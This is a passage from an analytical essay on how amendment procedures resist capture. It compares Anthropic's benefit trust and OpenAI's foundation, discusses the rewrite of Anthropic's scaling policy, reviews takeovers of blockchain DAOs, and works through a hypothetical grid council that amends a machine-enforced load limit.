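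The second row could change within a few years. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal stakes to charity. If the shares they give away stop voting with them, their 16% falls to about 3% and they lose the power to block a removal by that route. Their 50.1% of the vote on general matters would change only if the gifts counted as selling too many shares.

### The arguments over Anthropic's design

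Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think Anthropic's trust is workable because there is a way to remove it, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). They say only three companies have ever given the guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to use their power moderately because investors could remove them, and he says guardians at the other two companies damaged their missions by pushing too hard.

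The argument depends on investors controlling the switch. Since the listing, they have needed the founders' agreement to use it, so the trustees have more reason to worry about offending the founders than about offending the stock market. This is awkward for a body that exists partly to check the founders' judgement.

Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew the opposite conclusion from the failsafe. It complains that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on undisclosed terms, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The criticism is fair because Anthropic cites the trust as a reason to believe its promises, and people can't rely on the trust without knowing on what terms shareholders can overrule it.

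The trust has also been slow to use the power it does have. In early October 2026, it had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investors' representative, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's appointees would therefore not have a majority until the trustees filled the fourth seat.

The trustees include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. These experienced outsiders may well be good at choosing directors, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a particular safeguard is adequate.

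Anthropic's case for its trust begins with the limits of ordinary company law. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it wanted directors with incentives to balance profit and public benefit when a decision's effects reach "far beyond Anthropic". It also called the trust a modest experiment, which is a reason to keep a way of undoing it. In its prospectus, the company describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

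The founders' record gives this some support. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and says it chose not to build image and video generators. The founders have worked together since before 2021. But public investors and the trustees cannot test whether the founders' successors, or two remaining founders in 20 years, deserve the same confidence.

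### OpenAI's guardians and the staff who outlasted them

OpenAI's nonprofit directors once had far more formal power than Anthropic's trustees. They controlled the company outright, and in November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

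The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them. No outsider bought shares or won an election, and none of the defenses in the earlier sections would have made a difference. Fried argues that the attempt to remove Altman made OpenAI less safe by the directors' own standards, because they lost their seats and several researchers who worried about safety quit. His argument rests on one episode, and nobody can know what the company would have done if the directors hadn't tried.

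In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. According to Fried, the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security, so he thinks it matters little that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

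| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | Four of seven | All |
| Power over safety decisions | Advice only | Veto, through its committee |
| Separation from the company's board | Independent trustees | Nearly every foundation director is also a company director |
| Who could weaken it | Founders and employees voting together | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |

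On paper, the foundation is the stronger guardian in the first two rows, but the third row offsets much of that advantage, because people who sit on both boards lack the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with good performance. Fried also says that Altman selected the current directors. Fried expects them to do nothing drastic in the near term, but thinks a governance structure has to work even if their successors are less friendly.

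He also sees a weak point in OpenAI's need for money. If investors dislike the structure when OpenAI sells shares to the public, he expects the company to ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general, who are elected, would then matter more than the foundation's directors, and the Hershey case showed that an attorney general can have aims of his own.

Class E gives Anthropic's employees a formal say in whether the trust survives, so they can partly do by voting what OpenAI's employees did by threatening to leave. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation and may prevent one. But employees usually own shares in the company and often admire its founders, so they are unlikely to be neutral in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

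The grid council faces a similar threat if its members can leave. Suppose the trustees rightly veto the 95% limit, and the power producers threaten to quit the council and run their lines with a controller that has no verifier. If a divided grid would cost the region $200 million a year, and the looser limit only $50 million, the trustees do less harm by giving in. Their digital signatures don't help, because the producers aren't trying to change the specification. The region could remove the threat by making the verifier a legal condition of connecting to the grid, so producers would still have to use it if they left the council.

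### A pledge that changed while control stayed the same

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, while the trust was in place, and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

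The versions differ only when the safeguards are inadequate and a rival is close behind Anthropic. Only the old version calls for a pause then. Neither calls for one if the safeguards are adequate, and both do if the safeguards are inadequate and Anthropic is far ahead. A developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the rewrite removed the pledge in the situation where it would have been hardest to keep.

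The rewrite triggered no takeover defense because nobody had bought control. The policy is not part of the charter, so none of the votes that protect the trust applied to it. The trustees could advise the directors or replace the ones they had chosen, but according to the prospectus they have no vote on a company policy, so the rewrite could take effect without their approval.

This can be read as a legitimate revision, since Anthropic made the old pledge before it knew how competitive the industry would become. A developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, leaving the public still exposed to the danger and without the more cautious company. Anthropic has kept to this reasoning. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus describes slowing the frontier of AI as something the whole industry has to do together, while the company accepts outside evaluators on its own.

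The company has also kept some commitments under government pressure. Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog, points to its refusal to drop contract terms that barred the American military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk, until a judge blocked the label in March 2026. Parallax argues that the pause pledge failed "before governance matured", whereas these commitments survived. It may matter more that they were contract terms, which the government couldn't remove without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to adopt the new policy.

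On the other reading, the people bound by a rule weakened it once it began to constrain them. The pledge had value because it applied even when a pause would hurt. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant, and it has a large financial interest in the answer. According to *The Filing*, a post on another anonymous blog, thesythesis.ai, the trust has some oversight of the new system because it can ask for outside reviews of the risk reports. These reviews inform people about a risk but don't oblige the company to stop.

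The main question is how likely it is that somebody else would have caused the harm anyway. The grid's power producer could make the same argument as Anthropic. Suppose a neighbouring grid with no verifier will take the producer's extra sales if the limit stays at 90%, and the neighbour's blackouts would spread across the border. Raising the limit costs the region $50 million a year, after counting the producer's gain. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour takes the sales and brings the same risk, keeping the limit has an expected cost of $60*p* million a year. The region should keep the limit unless *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%.

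The argument isn't merely an excuse, but with these figures it requires high confidence. It would require less if the careful producer could also make the neighbour safer by staying in business, which is roughly what Anthropic believes about itself. In both cases, the party estimating *p* also profits from a high estimate, so someone without a stake in the answer should have to check it.

Both readings fit the known facts about the rewrite. Anthropic may have been right about the race and still set a bad precedent by changing the pledge unilaterally. Under the grid council's test, the new policy would count as looser because it permits development the old one would have stopped. The council would then need 67 votes and the consent of three trustees, who would have to publish their reasons if they refused. The rewrite might well have passed under those rules, with better evidence on the record.

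Anthropic could have come close to this by putting the pledge in its charter. Removing it would then have required approval from both the board, where the trust elects the majority, and the shareholders, among whom the founders have held most of the votes since the listing. The trust's directors and the founders would each have had a veto. The charter states only a very loose purpose. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed the company to developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions say "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version of the scaling policy plainly contradicts either phrase.

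A precise pledge in the charter would have been much harder to abandon, whether the reasons for abandoning it were good or bad. If pausing unilaterally turned out to help only a reckless competitor, any four founders could still block the pledge's removal, and so could the trust's directors.

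## When software-governed organisations are taken over

At Anthropic, people apply the company's policies and can argue about what they mean. Some organisations built on blockchains use software to apply their rules instead. Their members vote on a change, and a program carries out the result without further human approval. These organisations are the nearest working example of a machine-enforced agreement with a process for amending it, and outsiders have captured several of them.

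A blockchain is a record that many computers share and none can alter alone. It can also store programs that run exactly as written, such as one that takes deposits and makes loans without a bank. Someone must be able to update such a program, so its founders usually issue governance tokens, which anyone can buy and which normally carry one vote each. The token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of DAO voting rules, the major DAOs hold more than $8 billion in their treasuries.

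*Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure, used by Compound, a large lending program. Anyone with 25,000 of Compound's ten million tokens can submit a proposal. The program records how many votes each holder has, and voting lasts three days. A proposal passes if most votes favour it and at least 4% of the tokens, or 400,000, take part. The program then makes the change. Unlike a charter amendment, a proposal needs a majority of only the tokens that are voted.

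### Four takeovers

Steemit is a social network whose token holders elect 20 "witnesses" to run it. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witnesses rarely changed and that a few big holders might control their seats. In February 2020 Justin Sun, who ran the rival blockchain TRON, acquired 30% of the tokens. The witnesses froze his tokens, and the two sides fought over the 20 seats. Sun won, according to *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that TRON's team then took over maintaining the network.

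The freeze resembled a poison pill aimed at one named buyer. The people he wanted to replace imposed it, and no independent body existed to decide whether he was a real threat or they were merely protecting their seats.

In September 2021 an attacker took over Yuan Finance after buying only 4% of its tokens. The attacker passed a proposal that handed control of the program to their own code. They then created an almost unlimited number of new tokens and exchanged them for other people's money, taking about $280,000. The program's original developers had a veto but did not use it in time, though they did use it to stop later attempts on the treasury.

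The best-documented recent case is Compound's, in July 2024. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced 29 addresses that had moved about 564,000 tokens off exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound. Together the addresses held 6.8% of all tokens. Other holders suspected a stake of about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true figure.

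The attackers submitted three proposals, which *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes as attempts to move part of Compound's reserves into a vault the attackers controlled. The first two failed, but fewer people voted against each new attempt. The third had only about 119,000 votes in favour 34 minutes before the deadline. The attackers then cast another 564,000, and it passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Opponents had cast more than 630,000 votes but had almost no time to find more.

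Tornado Cash's own voters approved the proposal that let an attacker capture the DAO in May 2023. The proposal looked like one they had already accepted, but it contained a hidden function that let the attacker replace the code after the vote. The grid council could make the same mistake if its members voted on a summary of a new weather model and an engineer loaded a different file. Their approval should cover the exact file that the verifier will run.

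### How few votes it takes

Several studies have measured how concentrated votes are. The newest, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), covers 48 DAOs with large treasuries.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | Four large DAOs, votes from 2020 to 2022 | 3.2% to 7.7% of tokens voted on average; the top three or four voters could decide most votes |
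| Feichtinger and colleagues | 26 DAOs, March 31, 2024 | 5% of tokens voted on average; in three DAOs one person controlled most of the votes that holders had assigned |
| Pahari and colleagues | 48 DAOs, September 1, 2025 | The ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 |

In most DAOs, a token counts only if its holder has assigned its vote to somebody, possibly themselves, before voting starts. Feichtinger and colleagues also found that in six of the 26 DAOs, at least one holder who had not done so owned more tokens than all the assigned votes combined, and could have taken a majority by assigning them.

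Taking control of the largest DAOs is expensive despite low turnout. For each vote, Falk and colleagues multiplied the number of extra tokens an outsider would have needed to change the result by the token's price at the time. In most cases the cost was hundreds of millions of dollars, and they called these systems quite robust. Their paper is dated July 16, 2024, and the attackers won the vote at Compound that same month.

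The calculation assumes that nobody else changes their vote. It also leaves out the price rise that a large purchase would cause, so in that respect it understates the cost. But it counts the full purchase price as spent, although a buyer can sell the tokens again. If a stake costs $30 million and its price has fallen 10% by the time the buyer sells, control has cost $3 million plus fees. A buyer can also borrow the tokens, as the Compound attackers partly did, or buy other holders' votes without their tokens.

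Some buyers do leave quickly. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) found that the people behind two proposals at Aave, another lending program, held their tokens only while those proposals were open. Both passed, and the community later reversed them as harmful. Unlike the buyers in Manne's argument, someone who plans to empty a treasury and sell doesn't share in the damage.

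Feichtinger and colleagues therefore compared the value of each treasury, leaving out the DAO's own tokens, with the value of the tokens whose votes holders had assigned. Ampleforth's treasury was worth five times as much as those tokens, so an outsider who bought slightly more tokens than holders had assigned would have gained control of about $5 for every $1 spent. But the outsider would have struggled to find sellers, since the two exchanges the researchers checked had only about 9% of the tokens needed. The same comparison applies to the grid council, which has no treasury worth stealing, if the producer's $7 million a year takes the place of the treasury.

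### Timelocks

A timelock is a compulsory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect in software. The 2026 study of governance attacks includes 24 DAOs that vote directly on the blockchain. Nine of them have no timelock, and the others have timelocks of one to three days.

Another delay, between submitting a proposal and voting on it, prevents one kind of attack. Some lending programs offer "flash loans", which need no security because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion this way, gained two-thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, a DAO, and carried out their proposal at once through an emergency procedure. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The two-thirds requirement did not stop the attack, but if the program had counted votes a day after recording them, the attacker would have had to return the tokens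 before the count.

The delay after a vote is useful only if somebody can act during it. At Venus, a lending program, a proposal to hand over control passed in September 2021 after its author had promised $29 million in tokens to supporters. The developers cancelled it before it took effect. Yuan Finance also had people with a veto, but they missed the takeover proposal.

Delay works better when it also raises an attacker's costs. Some DAOs give votes only to holders who lock up their tokens, for as long as four years at Curve, an exchange. Attackers who lock up tokens still own them when the price falls. Pahari and colleagues report that no DAO with this rule has been attacked by someone who bought tokens to carry out the attack. At Balancer, though, a user known as Humpy gained 35% of the locked votes and steered about $1.8 million in rewards to a pool that earned the program $17,000. Dotan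 and colleagues count this as an abuse of the voting system. Locking therefore seems to deter quick thefts better than it deters people willing to hold their tokens for a long time.

Locking also concentrates power. Many holders dislike giving up their tokens for years, so they hand them to an intermediary that locks them and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes at Curve. Someone who wants to control Curve may find it easier to capture Convex instead.

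### Caps, vetoes and the right to leave

A cap on votes did not stop the attacker in any of the 28 incidents surveyed by Feichtinger and colleagues. A cap has little effect if one person can split their votes among many addresses. The Compound attackers' 682,000 votes averaged about 23,500 for each of their 29 addresses, so they could have cast them all under a cap of 25,000 per address by spreading them evenly.

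Some designers propose a softer limit called quadratic voting, in which votes grow with the square root of tokens held. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one address gets 100 votes, but spreading them over 100 addresses gives each address ten votes, for a total of 1,000. *Concave is the New Linear* argues that splitting tokens this way defeats the whole family of rules meant to restrain large holders.

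Checking identities would solve this, but only two of the 48 DAOs do it. One of them, Goldfinch, requires the check before a holder can vote, and holders have registered only 0.43% of its tokens. The grid council is better placed because its 20 members are known organisations.

Vetoes have the best record. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks by people who had acquired tokens for the purpose. Five failed, and in each case a trusted party could block the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This may slightly overstate the value of vetoes, since ordinary voters defeated the first attack on a DAO called Indexed Finance. The attack on Yuan Finance was among the five that succeeded, so a veto still depends on someone paying attention. After the 2024 attack, Compound's voters gave someone a veto, but 15 of the 48 DAOs still have nobody who can stop a proposal.

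The veto usually belongs to a small group whose members each hold a digital key. At Aave, any six of ten can cancel a proposal. This group could also block changes that most token holders want, and thieves who stole enough keys would have the same power. Optimism, which runs a network on top of the Ethereum blockchain, instead has two chambers, one where each token gets a vote and one where each person does. An attacker would have to capture both, but no attack on Optimism appears in the survey, so the design is untested.

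The last protection is a right to leave with one's share of the treasury, sometimes called "rage-quitting". Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens and a treasury of $1,000. A buyer pays $510 for 51 tokens and votes to take everything. If the holders of the other 49 can withdraw their $490 first, the buyer is left with $510, which is what the stake cost. The buyer still profits if the tokens trade below their share of the treasury, but that profit comes from holders who sold too cheaply, not from those who withdrew.

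In 2023, many members of Nouns, a DAO with a large treasury, used a right to leave with their shares of the treasury. They left because they were unhappy, not to escape a takeover. Feichtinger and colleagues think exits are too slow to stop an attack that nobody saw coming. Exits also work only if members can divide what the DAO controls. A lending program's customers can withdraw their deposits during a timelock, but a hospital that quit the grid council would still draw power from lines running at 95% of capacity.

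### A poison pill without a board

In December 2025 a member of Aave's DAO published *Aave Improvement Proposal (AIP): "The Poison Pill"*, which targeted Aave Labs, the company that built the software. *Aave DAO Faces Sovereignty Showdown Over Control of Protocol* (Lourdesamy, 2025) reported that the proposal followed changes to the revenue from Aave's website that critics said had bypassed the DAO. Under the proposal, the DAO would have sued Aave Labs for its code, brand, shares and past revenue, and stopped funding the company until it complied. The proposal's author called it intentionally extreme.

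It shares little with a corporate pill except the name, because it diluted nobody and nobody was buying control. Other members also spoke of a takeover. The Block's *'A hostile takeover attempt'* covers the anger when Aave Labs pushed a separate proposal, on who should own the brand, to a vote without its author's agreement. The vote took place over Christmas, most of the DAO's delegates abstained, and 55% of votes were against, according to Protos' *Is Aave Labs' proposal 'extractive'?*

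In February 2026 Aave Labs offered to give the DAO all revenue from its products, in return for funding that included 75,000 tokens. That is less than 0.5% of Aave's 16 million tokens, but it would be about 15% of the votes cast at the 3.2% turnout measured in 2024.

A real poison pill would be hard to build in a DAO. Most DAOs have no board to adopt one, so the power to create tokens belongs to whoever wins a vote. Pahari and colleagues found that 19 of the 48 DAOs can create new tokens without limit. Although this power resembles a shadow pill, it helps the attacker, who can use it after winning a vote, as the attacker at Yuan Finance did.

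### What a company has and a program lacks

Air Products spent about 16 months trying to buy Airgas, but an attempt to take over a software-governed organisation can take hours. In November 2023 an attacker bought voting tokens in Indexed Finance, proposed to take over its remaining assets, voted and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. Voters narrowly defeated the proposal. When a second attacker arrived six days later with more tokens, the defenders' only remaining defence was a proposal of their own that would have locked the assets away forever. They negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions and paid the attacker about $10,000 to withdraw.

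In a corporate takeover, both sides could have gone to court first. The court could have suspended the vote, ordered the buyer to identify itself and asked whether the defenders' response was reasonable, as Delaware judges do with poison pills. DAOs also lack directors who owe duties to all token holders. People who vote with other holders' tokens mainly risk their reputation and future assignments, and they may lose nothing when the token price falls.

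Outside authorities do sometimes take legal action against DAOs. An American regulator claimed that everyone who had voted in the Ooki DAO was liable for its violations of trading rules. Such claims may frighten honest voters with known names more than an attacker with 29 anonymous addresses, although Falk and colleagues saw no sign that people stopped voting in other DAOs.

Some DAOs have built substitute courts. In December 2023, an attacker tried to take 46 ether from Kleros, which settles disputes, by submitting a false list of approved changes. Somebody submitted a competing list, and the Kleros court chose it. In another version, anyone can certify a vote by putting up a deposit, and anyone can challenge the certificate by putting up another. Token holders of a different organisation judge the dispute, and the loser forfeits their deposit.

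These courts can catch a false vote count, but they would probably have approved the Compound attack, which followed the voting rules. An attacker can also buy tokens in the court. To judge whether a change serves its proposer at everyone else's expense, a court needs a broader mandate and judges who cannot buy their seats.

If other protections fail, a blockchain's users can reject an outcome by switching to a changed version of the blockchain. After a thief exploited a bug in 2016 to take about $50 million from a fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community adopted a version that undid the theft. Others kept the old one, which still runs as Ethereum Classic. Communities can rarely do this, and it wouldn't work for a power grid, because two versions of the same line can't run at once.

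The grid council can use an ordinary court or a regulator, because its members have names, addresses and property in one region. Its timelock has to last long enough for a judge to act. In the Airgas bylaw case, the first ruling came 23 days after the shareholder vote and the appeal took another 46, a total of 69 days. A three-day delay would be too short, but 90 days would cover both rulings.

If 95% really had become safe, waiting 90 days would cost the region about $2.5 million of the $10 million a year it stood to gain. Letting a harmful change through for the same 90 days would cost about $12 million. Emergency reductions in the limit should be exempt from the wait.

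The judge's order also has to reach the software in time, or the new limit could already be loaded when a council wins its case. The court or regulator could hold a digital key that pauses a pending change. If the key could only pause changes, someone who stole it could delay a looser limit but not impose one.

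## Combining the defenses in one amendment procedure: a worked example

The grid council could combine staggered seats, a supermajority, a vote cap, a delay and an outside guardian in one procedure for changing its 90% limit. The example below uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and no study has shown that they are the right ones.

### The procedure

Members elect three of the nine council seats each year. No bloc can cast more than 15 votes. Members count as a bloc if they share an owner, have a contract about how to vote, or have taken payment, and a court decides whether any of these applies. Five outside bodies each appoint one trustee. Changes need the following approvals.

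| Change | Council | Members | Trustees | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen a rule | Six of nine seats | 67 of 100 votes | Three of five must consent | 90 days |
| Tighten a rule | Six of nine seats | 67 of 100 votes | No role | None |
| Change this procedure | Six of nine seats | 67 of 100 votes | Three of five must consent | 90 days |

The trustees' veto, the staggered terms and the vote cap lapse after five years unless someone renews them.

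A producer needs at least two elections to win either five or six seats. If five are enough, it can lose one of the six contests, but if it needs six, it has to win them all. The drawback of requiring six is that any four council members can block a proposal. The procedure also leaves one way to weaken the rule, which is to redefine a term it depends on, for example by changing how engineers measure the load on a line.

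### A party that gathers 51 votes

Suppose the power producer that wants a 95% limit has five votes and gains another 46 by buying nine other members. If the court finds out, the cap cuts its 51 votes to 15. The producer then needs 18 of the other 49 votes to win a seat, so the attempt probably ends at the first election.

If the producer hides its ownership, the cap does nothing. The producer wins three seats at the next election and three more a year later, and can then propose 95%. The proposal fails because it needs 67 votes and the producer has 51.

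The producer can try to buy the missing 16 votes from four members of average size. The higher limit is worth $7 million a year to the producer, so it can offer each member up to $1.75 million a year. A member that bears less than about 2.9% of the $60 million in expected blackout costs would gain by accepting the full amount. Some of the 20 members probably bear less than that, since much of the cost of a blackout falls on households. The 67-vote requirement therefore makes capture more expensive but still possible.

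The trustees are harder to get past. The producer is unlikely to win over three separate appointing bodies. Because the trustees' terms are staggered, it would also need at least four years to get from its first friendly trustee to its third, plus the 90-day delay. Bribing sitting trustees would be faster, but bribery is easier to prosecute than buying companies.

### A bloc that refuses a tighter limit

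Suppose that after several hotter summers, new evidence shows that a 90% limit costs the region $30 million a year more than an 85% limit would. Producers and factories with 34 votes refuse to lower it. The other members have 66 votes, one short of the 67 needed. The cap doesn't apply, because the 34 votes belong to members with different owners and nobody has paid for them. Elections don't help, since they change the council but not the members' votes. The bloc can hold out indefinitely, and after five years the region has lost $150 million.

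If members can propose a tighter limit by petition and approve it with 51 votes, the 85% limit passes 66 to 34 and takes effect the same day.

North America's power grid has had a similar problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability rules, which normally need 67% approval in a vote of power companies and other stakeholders. After winter storms in 2021 and 2022 knocked out large amounts of generation, the federal regulator FERC told NERC to revise its cold-weather rule for power plants. The revision won 44.54% in its latest ballot, NERC (2025) reported, so the board used a special power to go ahead without the usual approval. The revision would also have failed under a simple-majority threshold.

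NERC's board first used such a power in August 2024, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*. The case involved solar farms, batteries and modern wind turbines, which can cut their output or disconnect when the grid's voltage or frequency is disturbed. In October 2023 FERC ordered a rule to keep them connected and said the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016, but the draft rule failed several ballots.

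The special power is available only when the regulator has ordered a rule on the subject. In this case, according to NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024), NERC held a technical conference, revised the draft and had 45 days to put it to another vote, in which 60% approval would allow the board to consider adopting it. FERC approved the rule in July 2025, and it took effect that August, 22 months after the order, according to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025).

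The final rule was weaker than the failed draft. NERC dropped frequency requirements that were stricter than the industry's voluntary standard. The companies had a reasonable case, since one panelist at the conference estimated that equipment with about 20 gigawatts of capacity couldn't meet the draft. Disconnecting that equipment could have made the grid less reliable. A group that refuses to tighten a rule may know something the others don't, which is a reason to make it explain its refusal in public, as happened at the conference, but not to give it a permanent veto.

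The grid council could copy both parts of this. Fifty-one votes would normally be enough to tighten the limit. If a tighter limit can't get 51 votes, the regulator could order one after publishing its evidence and hearing members' objections. NERC has decided that its own process is too slow. In February 2026 its board accepted plans to write rules faster, according to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*.

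### A captured guardian

If the producer wins over three of the five trustees and nobody else, it gains almost nothing. Trustees can only refuse a change, so the producer still needs six seats and 67 votes.

The owner of the power station near the city, which profits from a strict limit, has more use for friendly trustees, because three of them can refuse every loosening, including honest updates to the world model. If 95% has become safe, their refusal costs the region $10 million a year. Members can challenge the trustees' published reason in court, which would take about ten weeks if the judges moved as quickly as they did over the Airgas bylaw. But a trustee who claims to doubt the extreme heat forecasts is hard to prove wrong, so the obstruction might last until the veto lapses. Over five years it would cost $50 million, as much as a harmful 95% limit would cost in one year.

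The region can therefore tolerate this kind of capture better than capture by the producer, provided that the veto does eventually end.

### A government that tells members how to vote

Suppose the regional government owns utilities with 30 votes and licenses all the other members. It wants lower electricity bills before an election and orders everyone to vote for 95%. The cap reduces the government's own 30 votes to 15 but doesn't reduce the other 70, which have separate owners, so the proposal gets 85 votes. The government doesn't need to wait for council elections, because the sitting members work for organisations that need licences. If three of the bodies that appoint trustees depend on the government for their budgets, it can put pressure on all three at once.

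Only the 90-day delay remains. It gives a court time to stop an unlawful order, but a government with a majority in parliament can make its order lawful. It could also pass a law that lets the controller run without the verifier. The attempt therefore succeeds, probably within a few months.

A wider definition of a bloc would cover the order and reduce all 100 votes to 15, but the government could then change the definition by law. Giving a foreign regulator one of the keys that the verifier checks would help only until the government took control of the machines, which are on its territory.

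States can do the same to international bodies. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a system in which a special processor on each chip would enforce AI rules and states would vote to amend them. They mention splitting each state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect states to have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

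It isn't clear that a procedure should stop an elected government. The government answers to households that have no vote on the council, and NERC's rules improved because a regulator could overrule reluctant companies. The grid council can at least make the government act openly, since the trustees must publish their reasons, and the three-month delay gives voters time to object.

### Where the parts get in each other's way

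The vote cap and the 67-vote requirement work badly together, because the cap removes some of an owner's votes without lowering the number a proposal needs. The table shows what happens as one openly known owner gathers votes.

| Votes the owner holds | Votes that still count | Votes other members hold | Can members reach 67 to loosen? | Can the others reach 51 to tighten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
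| 15 | 100 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| 34 | 81 | 66 | Only with the owner's help | Yes |
| 49 | 66 | 51 | No | Yes |
| 51 | 64 | 49 | No | No |

So an owner can still block amendments, even though the cap limits what it can pass. The owner of the power station near the city could buy 49 votes, let the court discover the purchase, and make it impossible to loosen any rule.

Members could instead require a percentage of the votes that still count. This works well for tightening a limit, since the 49 other votes are far more than half of 64, but it is dangerous for loosening one. If the court wrongly treated a coalition of 69 votes as a single bloc, only 46 votes would count, and the other members' 31 votes would be enough for a 67% majority. Keeping the fixed threshold of 67 votes for loosening is safer, although it lets a large owner block a change for a while.

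The same mistake by the court could stop a legitimate majority from tightening the limit. A coalition of 69 votes that wanted a limit of 85% would have 15 votes after the cap, against 31. The members could avoid this by letting a tighter limit pass if it wins either 51 of all 100 votes or more than half of the votes left after the cap. But the station owner could then tighten the limit with 51 votes of its own.

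Making every tightening expire after a year unless 67 votes renew it would contain that danger, but it would also let the 34-vote bloc defeat tighter limits again. The bloc would lose the vote on 85%, wait a year and see the limit return to 90%. That return would in effect be a loosening, because the verifier would permit loads it had been blocking, but it would happen without a vote, consent or delay. It would be better to end a tighter limit after a year only if three trustees agree that the reason for it has gone.

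Staggered terms, delays and supermajority requirements can also combine to keep a wrong rule in place. Suppose the members have cut the limit to 85%. From July, one town's line can't carry enough power on hot evenings, so the operator has to cut off customers. Six council members refuse to propose a return to 90%, and the three who support it need three more seats.

If the next election is in April and the supporters win all three seats, the council and the members can vote that month. The trustees take 30 days and the delay adds 90, so the limit rises in August, more than a year after the cuts began. If seven council members had refused, the supporters would have needed two elections, and the town would have waited another year.

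It would help to let sixty-seven member votes and three trustees restore the last limit that passed the full procedure, without the council or the delay. The members already know how that limit works, so they would have less to learn than with a new one. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which software modules vote on changes to their own rules, and the previous version likewise stays available in case a change goes wrong.

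Aarne and Petrie generally assume that chips would block a return to an earlier version, because a state could otherwise claim to have installed stricter rules and then quietly go back to the old ones. The council can still restore an old limit by issuing it as a new version with a higher number, and the verifier can reject any file numbered lower than the last.

### What should lapse, and who should renew it

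An expiry date on the limit would be dangerous. If the 90% rule ended, the verifier would either have no limit to check or would block every action, and a grid controller that can't act may cause the blackout that the rule is meant to prevent. The limit should stay in force until the members change it. Expiry dates should apply only to powers that particular people hold or can abuse, such as the trustees' veto, council members' long terms and the cap.

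The 67-vote requirement should also stay. If it lapsed with the rest and a simple majority replaced it, a producer with 51 hidden votes and six council seats could approve a 95% limit the next morning, and the verifier would enforce it 90 days later.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, recently tested an expiring guardian. Its token holders gave a council of eight the power to cancel proposals after a vote. According to ENS's *Security Council*, the council could not propose anything itself. It could cancel a proposal if, for example, voters had a direct financial reason to vote against the organisation's interests. After two years, on July 24, 2026, anyone would be able to switch the power off.

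Token holders first backed a two-year extension in a non-binding vote. ENS DAO's *Renewal of the Security Council* set out that plan, under which only a vote of token holders could have extended the council's power again. The binding vote then failed, with 1.14 million votes in favour and 3.86 million against, according to the vote-tracking website Tally (2026). The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that a founder had blocked the renewal.

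Weeks later the token holders elected a new council on stricter terms, which katherine.eth had proposed in *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*. The new council needs five signatures to act, up from four, and token holders can remove members who exceed their mandate. ENS says the council will serve for two years.

The expiry date gave token holders a chance to insist on better terms, which they might not have had if the old council's power had continued automatically. But the binding proposal went up on June 29, only 25 days before the veto could end. The grid council should vote on renewal a year early, so that members who reject the first terms have time to agree on others.

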